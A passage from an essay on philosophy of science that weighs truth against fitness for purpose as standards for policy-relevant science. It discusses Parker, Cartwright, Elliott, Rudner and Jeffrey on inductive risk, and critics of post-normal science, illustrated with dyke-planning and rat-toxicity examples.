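One objection is that the standard is too demanding to use. The philosopher Katzav doubts that anyone can establish that climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes within stated margins. He proposes that scientists ask only whether the models' results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, so scientists can still ask whether a model is adequate for that when they can't tell whether it is adequate for prediction.

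The reply defends the account but may not help the council. If the council learns that a rise of 130 cm is a real possibility, it has a reason to consider the 5-metre dyke. To decide whether the extra metre is worth the money, it would also like to know whether the chance is 1% or 30%. Parker accepts that sometimes nobody will be able to establish that a model is adequate for any purpose of much interest, and calls this an unfortunate fact about our knowledge rather than a fault in her view.

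Parker argues that accurate representation can itself be a purpose, which answers those who may object that scientists sometimes just want an accurate picture of something. This makes the account hard to refute, but also less of a rival to the older view that models should be as accurate as possible. Someone who holds that view can now accept Parker's account and treat accuracy as a model's one, very demanding purpose.

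Parker also considers the complaint that she blames good models for their users' mistakes. If a forecaster feeds poor data into an excellent model, the fault seems to lie with the data. She replies that she only classes the model as inadequate *for that use*, and that scientists who can't get better data need to know whether the model will work with what they have. Her account also leaves open what they should change. In the second town's case, the forecast was sound as a forecast of the global average, and the council could have used it after adding a survey of the sinking ground.

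The last worry is that the account makes accuracy look no more important than ease of use. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, and says only that the wrong practical features can stop scientists from reaching their goals just as surely as inaccuracy can. That is true, but inaccuracy can be harder to notice. A council soon finds out that a model is too slow or too complicated, while it may not find out for decades that the model was wrong.

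### Being right only about what the job requires

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that empirical adequacy is the wrong minimum standard for a theory, because many jobs depend on only a few of a theory's claims. A theory is "empirically adequate" if most of its claims about observable facts, or at least the central ones, are roughly correct. Philosophers have usually treated this as a minimum, even when they doubt that science can find the truth about things nobody can observe. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright compare requiring it to buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife costs less and cuts bread better.

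One of their examples is that some economic models of the business cycle treat all consumers as identical. Identical consumers have no reason to trade with each other, so the models predict no trade, which is wildly wrong. But an economist who only wants to know how total consumption and leisure move may find that the models do well, and that adding individual differences would obscure the mechanism.

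Another example is the econometrician David Hendry's work on forecasting. In some parts of the economy, the underlying causes change often and unpredictably, so a model of them is soon out of date. Hendry recommends models that do not describe the causes but adjust quickly after a change. These models forecast the target quantity reasonably well but many other quantities badly.

A model can even be useful without predicting anything about its subject. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin only when at least two thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins still ended up in separate neighbourhoods. This model can't predict how segregated a real city will be, but it shows how a city could become segregated even if its residents have only mild preferences. An official who had assumed that segregation must come from strong prejudice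 would learn that it can have another cause.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright sum up their position with the phrase "truth is no trump". Their argument is much more careful than the phrase, which resembles Funtowicz and Ravetz's boldest claims. They hold that a theory must be right, or right enough, about whatever facts the job depends on. If curing a stomach ache requires facts about microbes invisible to the naked eye, scientists must get those facts right. They reject only the demand that a theory also be right about everything else.

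It is hard to know that a model is right about the facts that matter when it is wrong about so many others. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright suggest relying on a record of success in similar cases, or on understanding the situation well enough to see why the model should work. Where lives are at stake, they recommend prototypes, repeated checks and safety margins. These precautions are sensible, and a council that can afford the higher dyke might well build it for this reason.

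But their most convincing examples come with quick feedback. Hendry's models can catch up because the next quarter's figures arrive in three months. A council that has built a dyke for 2100 can't wait for that kind of correction. When the prediction that matters can't be checked in time, the model's other predictions are some of the best evidence available, and a model that gets most of them wrong deserves suspicion. Empirical adequacy may therefore be worth asking for as a check, even if the job doesn't require it.

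### Quick assessments and slow ones

The timing problem is more serious for regulators, because chemicals stay on the market while regulators wait for results. Elliott and McKaughan (2013), in *Non-Epistemic Values and the Multiple Goals of Science*, argue that people can legitimately judge scientific work by how well it meets its users' needs as well as by how well it fits the world. "Non-epistemic" values, such as speed, cost or the protection of health, do not indicate whether a claim is true.

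California tried out a quick method of chemical risk assessment. As Lusk and Elliott describe it, the method was slightly more likely than the standard one to classify safe chemicals as harmful and harmful ones as safe, but it was much faster. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals remained on sale unassessed. Elliott and McKaughan concluded that the less accurate method could protect the public better.

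Some invented figures show how this could happen. An agency has 120 chemicals to assess, of which 30 are harmful, and leaves each one on the market until it has a result. The slow method assesses one chemical a month and is always right. The quick method assesses ten a month and is wrong about one in ten of both the harmful and the safe chemicals. After a year, the slow method has covered 12 chemicals and identified about 3 harmful ones, so about 27 harmful ones are still on sale. The quick method has covered all 120, missing 3 harmful chemicals and wrongly classing 9 safe ones as harmful.

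Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the exposure is and how useful the 9 safe chemicals were. But the example does not really set usefulness against truth. By the end of the year, the agency is treating 108 of the 120 chemicals correctly with the quick method, but only about 93 with the slow one: the 12 it has assessed and the 81 safe ones it has left alone by default. Although the quick method is less accurate per chemical, it is more accurate for the market as a whole, so someone who cared only about how many chemicals the agency classified correctly by then would choose it too.

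### How practical goals enter the assessment

Elliott and McKaughan sometimes wrote that practical values can "trump" epistemic ones. This alarmed critics such as the philosopher Daniel Steel, who seems to have been thinking of scientists fudging data for a good cause. Lusk and Elliott think the word "trump" caused much of the alarm, and they use Parker's account instead.

Lusk and Elliott start from the premise that if the only goal of assessing a scientific claim is to find out whether it is true, then only indicators of truth are relevant. Defenders of the "value-free ideal", who want to keep moral and political values out of the assessment of evidence, accept this and conclude that practical values are irrelevant. Anyone who wants to give practical values a role therefore has to say that assessment has further goals, or else count a claim's usefulness as evidence that it is true, which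 Lusk and Elliott dismiss as wishful thinking.

They bring in the further goals by changing the claim being assessed. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that people should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious, and he discussed the example of checking whether a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. His critic Richard Jeffrey replied with the case of a polio vaccine. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so on Rudner's view a scientist might have to both accept and reject the same statement about the vaccine.

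Lusk and Elliott avoid this by writing the purpose into the hypothesis. Evaluators ask whether the claim that the buckles are free of defects is adequate for making trouser belts, and not only whether it is true. The claim is adequate if manufacturers who rely on it are very likely to produce belts that hold trousers up. Evaluators ask separately whether it is adequate for making seat belts, where the buckle has to hold an adult in a crash. They can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction. Under this scheme, the speed of an assessment method can also be proper evidence that the method is adequate for regulating chemicals on time, though not that a chemical is harmful.

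On this view, a method must meet several requirements at once. California's quick method needed to be accurate enough, fast enough, and predictable enough for manufacturers to know how regulators would treat their products. A very accurate method that treated every chemical differently would fail on speed and predictability, and a method below the required accuracy would fail however fast it was. This addresses the worry about fudged data reasonably well, provided somebody has set the accuracy requirement high enough.

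But the disagreement shifts to what the purpose requires. Lusk and Elliott say that "effective regulation" is open to many interpretations. A chemical company and the parents of a sick child would set different requirements, so both could apply the framework correctly and reach opposite conclusions. When two methods both meet the requirements, evaluators still have to weigh speed against accuracy to decide which is fitter, and Lusk and Elliott concede that in this limited sense one value may still trump another. The framework's main benefit is that people have to write down the purpose and the requirements, so outsiders can see what they are arguing about.

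### Data and their later users

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, argue that we should judge data, like models, by their adequacy for a purpose. Data come from an interaction between an instrument and the world, so they depend on the instrument as well as on what happened. A rain gauge that shows 35 mm on a windy day has probably missed some of the rain. A meteorologist might correct the figure to 41 mm, which could be slightly too high. She can still use the uncorrected reading to establish that more than 10 mm fell, and the corrected one to establish that less than 100 mm did.

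Large errors sometimes don't matter. To test whether an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, a scientist needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that is wrong by several million years is adequate, as long as it is precise and wrong by the same amount for both events. If the scientist dates the two events by different methods, a similar error in either method could ruin the comparison.

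Researchers can also use the purpose to decide which errors to look for, and this can bring their results closer to the truth. Marcott and colleagues (2013) combined temperature records from 73 sites to reconstruct the global temperature over the past 11,300 years. They wanted to know how unusual recent temperatures were, and realised that their method might have smoothed away short warm periods. They tested it on artificial data that contained rapid changes, estimated how much it missed, and revised their result. The first version implied that recent temperatures were higher than during about 82% of the period. After the correction, the figure was about 72%.

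Data are often useful beyond the purpose they were collected for, and they can be adequate for a purpose that nobody foresaw. The Mars rover *Curiosity* carried accelerometers to help it navigate and stay upright. Lewis and colleagues (2019) reprocessed the readings to measure small changes in gravity as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. They inferred that the rock beneath was too porous to have ever lain under 5 km of sediment, which counted against one theory of how the mountain formed.

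In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis bases an objection on this flexibility. She argues that when one group generates data and another uses them, adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate the data. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes. She also distinguishes three meanings of "data model", which Bokulich and Parker apply to any product of processing data, from a corrected reading to a graph.

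Tide gauge data are an example of the problem. An office that publishes monthly averages to track the long-term rise of the sea has good reason to smooth out storms. An engineer who later downloads the averages to design a dyke needs the storm peaks, which the averaging has removed. The office could not have judged the data by the engineer's purpose because it didn't know about it, and the engineer may not know about the smoothing.

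Bokulich and Parker offer a partial answer. They stress that a dataset's history is relevant to anyone who reuses it, and that its adequacy can depend on whether it comes with a proper description of how it was made. A clear note about the averaging would have warned the engineer. They also grant that highly accurate and detailed data will usually be adequate for a broader range of purposes. But a producer can meet these standards without knowing the eventual purpose, which is more or less what Wallis's objection requires. Producers of data for unknown users have good reason to aim for accuracy and full documentation, and to leave judgements of adequacy to those users.

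### Comparison with post-normal science

The philosophers agree with Funtowicz and Ravetz that judging a policy-relevant model requires asking who will use it and for what. Both groups distrust general confidence in a model based on a few good matches with data, and both allow people outside the research team to take part. Haasnoot and colleagues, for instance, worked with stakeholders to decide what their model had to achieve.

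Adequacy for purpose applies more widely than post-normal science, which is meant for policy questions that meet Funtowicz and Ravetz's four conditions. A classroom model of the atom, for example, can be adequate or inadequate when none of those conditions holds. Funtowicz and Ravetz say more about who should do the judging. Parker defines success and describes the evidence for it, but does not propose anything like their extended peer community.

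Her account also doesn't settle whose purpose should count, so it doesn't rule out the mayor who wants a low forecast. Bokulich and Parker set this kind of problem aside in a footnote by assuming that the purposes are ordinary scientific ones, consistent with values such as knowledge, understanding and truth. This assumption excludes the mayor, but it relies on a commitment to truth that they don't argue for there.

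These philosophers deny that a model has to be true as a whole, or as accurate as possible, before anyone can rely on it. None of them claims that truth is irrelevant to science. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright come closest, but they still want theories to be right about the facts that a job depends on. Lusk and Elliott say that assessment has goals besides truth, and that people can still ask whether a claim of adequacy is true. The forecasters at the National Hurricane Center can tolerate many false assumptions in their storm-surge model, but their purpose is still to predict correctly whether the water will reach a dangerous level.

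## Arguments for keeping truth as the standard

In the defensible version of truth as the standard for policy-relevant science, scientists should try to say true things, including about how unsure they are, and reviewers should judge a result mainly by how likely it is to be true. Usefulness can guide what scientists study and how quickly they work, but it should never count in favour of a particular answer. Defending this standard doesn't require claiming that scientists are ever certain, or that every true statement is worth an official's time.

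This position is compatible with the mild version of fitness for purpose but conflicts with the strong version, which makes fitness the only test, and with the founders' bolder remarks about truth.

### Claims about fitness are true or false

When an engineer tells the first town's council that the sea-level forecast is good enough for choosing a dyke, her statement can be true or false. On Parker's definition, for instance, a model is adequate for a type of use if its users are very likely to succeed with it, and whether they are is a matter of fact. The council therefore still has to ask whether the engineer's statement is true, even if it stops asking that about the forecast itself.

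The council could try to avoid this by judging the engineer's statement by its fitness too, asking whether it is useful to say that the forecast is useful. The mayor, who has promised a cheap dyke, would find it useful to say so even if the dyke won't protect the town. Councillors who object that it won't are again asking what is true. Unless they ask that, they can't tell a fit forecast from one that people merely like to call fit.

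Ravetz seems to have noticed the problem. The sociologist Karpińska (2021), in *Wiedza, władza, niepewność* ("Knowledge, power, uncertainty"), quotes a 2012 article in which he admits that he and Funtowicz never seriously discussed quality. If quality is not about truth, he asked, what can it be except popularity? The only simple definition he could give was "fitness for function", which he thought presupposed much more than it explained.

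However, the argument doesn't show that truth is the right standard for the forecast itself. People judge a ladder by whether it holds them up, not by whether it is true, even though a statement about it, such as "this ladder will hold 100 kg", is true or false. Someone who prefers quality as the standard can say the same about a computer model.

The comparison with a ladder works well for models, which people use and which can contain false assumptions without doing harm. It works less well for what the forecasters tell the council. "The sea will rise by 40 cm, give or take 50" is a statement, and the council uses it by taking it to be roughly right. Nobody can apply the standard of fitness without reference to truth, so the argument refutes the claim that truth is irrelevant, but not the claim that a forecast only has to be as accurate as its use requires.

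### Useful information and the relevant facts

The philosopher of science Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, describes a case from the history of astronomy that is awkward for people who think usefulness depends on truth. When Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth around the Sun came out in 1543, his publisher, Osiander, had slipped in a preface telling readers that the hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as astronomers could rely on them for calculation. He had a decent argument for this, because astronomers already knew that two different geometrical constructions could produce exactly the same motion in the sky, so good predictions could not show which one was real. Ptolemy's older system, with the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets nearly as well as Copernicus's, and Norton thinks it could have caught up with some tinkering.

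Osiander judged a theory by its fitness for a purpose, and for that purpose he was right. A person who wanted to know where to look for Mars next March could use a false theory. Ptolemy's system was wrong about things its users didn't need to know, but it was useful because it gave nearly true answers about where the planets would appear.

Whether the planets orbit the Earth or the Sun became important when people acquired new purposes. A space agency that assumed Mars orbited the Earth would have trouble landing a probe there. Copernicus could also explain why the planets all seem to wobble in time with one another, which Ptolemy's followers had to treat as a coincidence. They seem to do so because people watch them from a planet that is also moving.

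The case therefore supports Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright's view that a theory has to be right only about what the job requires. It also shows that this view leaves out later jobs. Nobody in 1543 knew what those would require, and a true theory is more likely than a merely convenient one to work for a job nobody has thought of yet.

Some useful statements are deliberately false. A sign may give a bridge's limit as 10 tonnes when the bridge can bear 15, because drivers misjudge their loads. The sign is useful only because an engineer worked out the true figure before somebody chose the margin. If the engineer had also taken off a third without saying so, the person choosing the margin would not have known how strong the bridge was.

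Norton also objects that philosophers often call simplicity and explanatory power "values" or "virtues" when describing how scientists choose between theories, a habit he blames largely on Thomas Kuhn. He thinks these words suggest that scientists prize simplicity for its own sake and are free to prize something else. In his view, simplicity is only a means of getting closer to the truth, and whether it works depends on what the world is like, just as deciding to value animal entrails would not make them a good guide to the future.

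This is a good test for the founders' own measures of quality. Their NUSAP notation gives a number a pedigree score from 0 to 4 for each aspect of how it was produced. Karpińska quotes their contrast between a number from exhaustive measurement and one that somebody happened to give over the telephone. Most people would prefer the measured number, but only because measured numbers are usually closer to the actual value. If the telephone guesses were regularly closer, the council should use those.

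Not every score has this kind of justification. Karpińska notes that in the table for statistical information, negotiated definitions and standards rank above scientific ones. Negotiation might produce a definition of unemployment that more people find relevant, which is useful, but it doesn't make the count of unemployed people more accurate. Funtowicz and Ravetz could fairly reply that they meant to score more than accuracy. But then users need to see the scores for relevance and accuracy separately, because a highly relevant number can still be wrong.

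### When a convenient result passes for a good one

If people consider usefulness when they assess a result, they may accept it because it is convenient. This wishful-thinking objection is probably the main reason many scientists distrust talk of fitness for purpose.

According to Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers responded to the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s by separating the discovery of an idea from its justification. A scientist's culture and politics might influence which ideas occurred to her, but only reason and evidence could justify them. In *How Robust Is “Socially Robust Knowledge”?*, the sociologist Weingart (2019) adds that writers such as Robert Merton, Karl Popper and Michael Polanyi had watched fascist and socialist governments use science for their own ends. They knew that politics could influence science, and they wanted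 a standard that would help people resist that influence.

The usual reply to the objection is that purposes may influence the choice of a question or a method, but not the answer. Hardly anyone objects to letting purposes influence the choice of question, because a government that pays for research on floods rather than beetles doesn't make the findings about floods less true.

One of Weingart's examples is a good test of the distinction. Under German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, the agriculture minister, a member of the Green Party, thought the country's commission on biological safety was too friendly to genetically modified organisms. Her ministry divided the commission into two panels. One went on assessing modified products as before, while the other dealt with their distribution and had to consider new criteria such as ethics and the protection of consumers and conventional farmers.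 Weingart sees this as an attempt to adapt the expertise to Green values while keeping the commission's scientific reputation.

That may well have been the motive, but much of the change looks acceptable. Whether modified crops will harm conventional farmers is a different question from whether the crops are safe, and a minister is entitled to ask it. Altering the verdict on safety because it was unwelcome would have been wishful thinking. Replacing the experts with more agreeable ones comes much closer to wishful thinking, and Weingart says the administration of George W. Bush did this with an advisory committee on health.

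Methods are harder to classify, because a choice of method can settle the answer in advance. Suppose a company testing a chemical that may act like a hormone picks a strain of rat that barely responds to hormones. Officially it has chosen only a method, so a better test is whether people would have made the same choice if they had expected the opposite result. California's regulators wanted a quick method because the slow one left too many chemicals unassessed, and that reason applies whatever the verdict on a particular chemical. The company would have no reason to choose that strain if it wanted to find an effect.

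Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can require it to justify its method before it has any results. They can also test the method on a known hormone. If the rats don't react, this comparison with the facts shows that the method doesn't work.

Defenders of quality can reply that truth as a standard doesn't prevent wishful thinking either. The mayor can insist that his low forecast is true, and Funtowicz and Ravetz at least tell reviewers to ask who ordered it and why. This is a reasonable defence of their checklist, but the mayor's critics are in a stronger position if everyone agrees that the forecast is supposed to be true. Norton points out that when two people disagree about a matter of fact, at least one of them is wrong, whereas people with conflicting values may have to agree to disagree. If the mayor and the engineer disagree about whether the sea will rise by more than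 a metre, the engineer can bring evidence, but they can both be right about whether the forecast serves its purpose if they have different purposes.

Ravetz later raised a similar difficulty himself, in notes for a workshop at InSIS, an institute at the University of Oxford. He asked how a movement of critical scientists would distinguish real science by good citizens from pseudo-science by bad populists. A sensible first step is to check which of them have their facts right.

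### Inductive risk and a test on fifty rats

A popular compromise is for scientists to report how likely a claim is to be true and for officials to weigh values and purposes and make the decision. Truth would then be the standard for the scientists. The main objection to this division of labour is inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Rudner (1953) gives the best-known statement of the problem in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of their job. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. For example, people need to be very sure before they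 accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison. Rudner also thought it would be interesting to know how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough. He considered it a weak argument to say that values enter science when scientists choose a problem, since critics could answer that the choice comes before the science starts.

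A hypothetical safety test illustrates the argument. A laboratory gives a new chemical to 50 rats. In this strain, 10% of untreated rats develop liver tumours, so if the chemical is harmless, about 5 of the 50 should have them. If the chemical is harmful, it doubles the rate to 20%. The number of rats with tumours varies by chance, so the laboratory has to choose how many are enough to call the chemical harmful.

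| Rats with tumours needed for a verdict of "harmful" | Chance of condemning a harmless chemical | Chance of clearing a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 23% | 10% |
| 8 or more | 12% | 19% |
| 9 or more | 6% | 31% |
| 10 or more | 2% | 44% |

With 50 rats, changing the cut-off to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Many researchers follow a convention that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Here that means a cut-off of 10, which would clear almost half of harmful chemicals. Rudner quotes the remark in a statistics textbook of the time that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

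The laboratory finds tumours in 8 rats. It would call the chemical harmful with a cut-off of 7 and harmless with a cut-off of 9. On Rudner's view, the scientists have to decide which mistake they would rather risk.

Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because their job is to assign probabilities. Suppose that one in four chemicals of this type is harmful. The chance of finding exactly 8 rats with tumours is 11.7% if the chemical is harmful and 6.4% if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the chemical is harmful:

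(0.25 × 0.117) / (0.25 × 0.117 + 0.75 × 0.064) ≈ 0.38

One regulator is considering the chemical as a dye for children's sweets. Other dyes are available, so she will ban it if the chance of harm is above 20%. Another is considering it as a coating for aircraft parts. Few people touch the parts and the coating has no good substitute, so he will ban it only if the chance is above 60%. Both can use the laboratory's estimate of 38%, which leads her to ban the dye and him to allow the coating. If the laboratory had reported only "harmful" or "harmless", one of them would have been misled. Jeffrey makes the same argument with a polio vaccine that might be given to a child or to a monkey.

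Reporting the probability also prevents a common misunderstanding. Rudner says that someone who works at the 5% level will be wrong about one time in twenty, but the 5% is the rate of false alarms among harmless chemicals, not the share of "harmful" verdicts that are wrong. With a cut-off of 9, about 6% of harmless chemicals would be called harmful. Because three quarters of the chemicals are harmless, about one in five of the laboratory's "harmful" verdicts would be wrong.

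Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He answered that determining that the probability is 38% is just accepting the hypothesis that it is 38%, which still requires a value judgement. This argument seems hasty, because a toxicologist can be 38% confident that a chemical is harmful without first accepting a second claim about her own confidence. If she did need to accept the second claim, she would presumably need a third to support it, and so on without end.

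A better objection is that scientists make risky judgements before they have a probability to report. Douglas developed this in her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. One of her main examples is research on dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Suppose that 2 of the laboratory's 8 slides are borderline. If the pathologist doesn't count them, the count falls to 6 rats with tumours, and the same calculation gives a probability of 11% rather than 38%. The first regulator would then allow the dye in sweets. She would think she had made all the value judgements herself, although the pathologist's decision about those 2 slides had effectively settled the matter.

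Douglas thinks that a scientist in this position is responsible, like anyone else, for the foreseeable results of her mistakes, and may take those results into account when the evidence leaves the matter open. Douglas lets values influence how much evidence a scientist demands before making a claim, but she does not let them replace evidence, as they would if the pathologist saw no tumour because a tumour would cost her employer money. Douglas must therefore reject the mayor's low forecast as firmly as a defender of truth would.

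Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defended the value-free ideal in a 2013 paper, thinks that scientists can avoid even this much by hedging their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. The chance of error is then no greater than for the ordinary facts that everybody relies on, so nobody has to weigh the harm from a mistake. For example, the pathologist can say that 6 slides show tumours and 2 are borderline, and the laboratory can report that the probability of harm is between 11% and 38%. If the regulator's threshold of 20% lies inside that range, the evidence doesn't settle her decision, and it is better for her to know that.

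Hedging works well for two slides, but a large assessment may involve hundreds of judgements like this. Even in the rat test, the laboratory assumed that one chemical in four is harmful and that a harmful one exactly doubles the rate of tumours. If it hedged every assumption, the range might run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which would be correct but too wide to be useful. If it hedged only some, somebody would have to decide which errors were worth mentioning. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but still thinks that science advisers can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. Part of her case concerns how advisers have to report their results. For example, if the regulator's form has only the boxes "low", "medium" and "high", a toxicologist with a range of 11% to 38% has to choose one.

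Norton thinks Rudner showed only that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society, which few people doubt. He adds that most scientific hypotheses are mundane and have no dire consequences. That is probably true of science as a whole, but it is a poor argument for keeping truth as the standard in policy-relevant science, which people commission because the consequences matter.

Jeffrey and Betz seem to be right about the rat test. A report that gives the counts, the borderline slides and the assumed share of harmful chemicals leaves very little for the laboratory's values to influence, and anyone who disagrees with an assumption can redo the calculation. Douglas and Steele are more convincing about large assessments, in which nobody can list every judgement. Scientists who can't remove their value judgements can still state the important ones, which is what Rudner wanted. He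 thought making these judgements unconsciously left part of scientific method "scientifically out of control".

Neither side's case gives much support to replacing truth with quality. In all the examples, people come to harm because somebody was wrong, whether about the poison in a drug or a tumour on a slide. If there were no fact about whether the chemical causes tumours, the pathologist would have no mistake to worry about. Rudner and Douglas give good reasons to doubt that science can be free of values, but those reasons depend on the difference between truth and error.

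### Belief and acceptance

Jeffrey's solution has the odd result that scientists never accept any hypothesis, although they often seem to. The philosopher Isaac Levi offered an alternative in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), where he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it in pursuit of a particular goal. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis as true needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Levi thought this standard could come from the aims of inquiry, which are to find truths and avoid errors, and that the practical consequences of a mistake could matter only when somebody acted.

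L. Jonathan Cohen, another philosopher, later made a similar distinction between belief and acceptance. In his terms, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. People can't usually choose what they believe, but they can choose what to accept. A defence lawyer, for instance, may accept for the purposes of the trial that her client is innocent while privately believing that he did it.

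The first regulator is in much the same position as the lawyer. She thinks there is a 62% chance that the dye is harmless, so she would bet on that at even odds. But for the purpose of regulating sweets, she accepts that it is harmful. The second regulator has the same evidence and degree of belief, but accepts that the dye is harmless for the purpose of regulating aircraft parts. They don't contradict each other, because each has adopted a premise only for a particular purpose.

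This suggests a simple way to reconcile truth and quality as standards. Truth would remain the standard for belief, so people would change their minds about the chemical only when they had new evidence. Officials could still accept whatever premise suited the decision, because acceptance would be judged by usefulness. Funtowicz and Ravetz's quality would then be a standard for premises, and their only mistake would be presenting it as a replacement for truth. This reading is generous, but it fits much of what they say about acting before anyone is certain.

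The treaty needs at least one amendment, because acceptance also depends on how likely a claim is to be true. The first regulator accepts that the dye is harmful because she thinks there is a 38% chance that it is. If she thought the chance was 2%, she would allow the dye in children's sweets. Usefulness affects how high the probability must be for her to accept the claim, but she can't use it to work out what the probability is.

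Another difficulty is that policy-relevant science often comes from committees, and it isn't clear that a committee believes anything. Thirty experts may sign a report even though none of them feels that every sentence in it is true. The sentences are premises they have agreed to put forward. If so, nearly everything an official reads is a matter of acceptance, and truth would be the standard only for what the experts privately believe. This is probably the best argument that a defender of quality can take from Cohen's distinction.

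But a committee usually writes for many readers and can't adapt its premises to all of them. If it called the chemical harmful to protect children, it would mislead the aircraft regulator. An honest probability is the statement that serves both regulators, and the committee can only produce one by asking how likely the chemical is to be harmful. Other people can also check whether the committee's probabilities are well calibrated, without knowing what any of its members believed.

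The distinction between belief and acceptance is also easy to abuse. A regulator who says "this dye is harmful" when she means "we are treating this dye as harmful" will give most people a false idea of the evidence. If further tests clear the dye, people may reasonably feel that she misled them, although her decision was sensible. Officials who rely on the distinction have to tell the public which one they are expressing.

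### Weingart and Karpińska on post-normal science

Most of these arguments apply to anyone who prefers usefulness to truth. Weingart and Karpińska have criticised Funtowicz and Ravetz's version more directly.

In a 1997 article, Weingart argued that post-normal science contained no new epistemology, meaning no new account of what knowledge is or how people get it. He thought it revisited an earlier debate about the "finalization thesis", which a group of German scholars put forward in the 1970s. According to that thesis, outside interference harms a field of research while researchers are still working out its basic theory, but once the theory is mature, society can direct the field towards practical goals without damaging it.

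The comparison is partly fair because both proposals let social goals guide research, but they apply to nearly opposite situations. The German group wanted outside goals to guide a field once its theory was settled, while Funtowicz and Ravetz want them to play a part when the facts are uncertain. But Weingart's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. A new way to run an inquiry need not involve a new idea of knowledge, and most of what Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend, such as scoring the pedigree of numbers, makes sense under the old idea.

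Weingart's later essay is mainly about a related idea, the "socially robust knowledge" of Helga Nowotny, Peter Scott and Michael Gibbons. In their 2001 book *Re-Thinking Science*, they wanted science to be more open to the concerns of the society around it. Weingart finds no definition of socially robust knowledge in the book, but he does find a circular claim, that reliable knowledge must also be socially robust if it is to remain reliable. Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons repeatedly promise to protect the "epistemological core" of science, which Weingart takes to have something to do with its reliability and independence, and then say that this core is empty.

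He thinks such vagueness is popular because it hides a dilemma. A democratic government gets its authority from votes, while experts get theirs from knowing things that most voters don't. Scholars often try to reconcile the two by weakening the claim that expert knowledge is true, since it is easier to let everyone take part if that knowledge is closer to negotiable opinion. But governments consult experts partly because their advice is credible, and experts whose knowledge is only opinion have little credibility.

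This is a good argument against softening the claim to truth to make science more democratic, but a weaker one for truth itself. Governments may want credible advisers, but that doesn't show that the advisers know anything, and the British experts who played down mad cow disease did a lot of harm because they were credible. Funtowicz and Ravetz could also say that experts who admit their uncertainty will keep the public's trust for longer. They may be right, but admitting uncertainty is part of telling the truth, so this is no reason to give up truth as the standard.

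In her 2021 article, a heavily revised version of her 2018 paper on science's escape "from truth to quality", Karpińska objects that quality and truth are hard to separate, because researchers who work to assure quality are usually also trying to find out the truth about what they are studying. She also thinks Funtowicz and Ravetz give the replacement of truth surprisingly little attention, considering how much depends on it. She compares them with the Edinburgh school, a group of sociologists who from the 1970s on defended a radical theory of truth, in which what counts as true depends on the society in question. On her account, Funtowicz and Ravetz have no such theory and just reject truth as the goal.

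Karpińska also has practical complaints. In a single article, Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science a conception, a mode, a position, a perspective, an idea and a scheme. Few people use the NUSAP notation, the most distinctive part of post-normal science, so it is hard to say whether it works. Karpińska cites a study by Anna Wesselink and Rob Hoppe of about 100 articles on post-normal science, most of which recommend dialogue with stakeholders and don't mention NUSAP.

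Her main conclusion is that post-normal science is a political procedure labelled as a science. She draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that scholars build their authority by imposing a definition of science that favours their own skills. This could be true of Funtowicz and Ravetz, but it is a weak objection, because physicists who insist that science is about truth also benefit from their definition and aren't wrong for that reason.

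The claim that post-normal science is a political procedure is more useful. People judge political procedures by whether they are fair and give those affected a say, not by whether they are true. Funtowicz and Ravetz would reject the description, since they insisted that post-normal science is a kind of science and not merely politics. But if Karpińska is right, part of the dispute comes from applying one standard to two things. A town meeting that is of high quality in every sense the founders intended can fairly settle how much flood risk to accept, but it can't settle how far the sea will rise.

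## Combined standards and their use in government agencies

Some scholars avoid choosing between truth and usefulness by applying the requirements in order. Work must first be scientifically acceptable, no matter how useful it is. It must then also help with the decision, and those affected must have reason to accept how researchers produced it.

Scientific acceptability is a weaker requirement than truth, because acceptable work may still turn out to be wrong. Roughly, work is acceptable if competent scientists can find no serious fault in it, given what anyone could know at the time. SAPEA, a consortium of academies, produced the review *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019) for the European Commission. The review calls methodological rigour the most important means of judging scientific insights, but denies that scientific advice is "a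 direct representation of an objective 'truth'".

### When the criteria conflict

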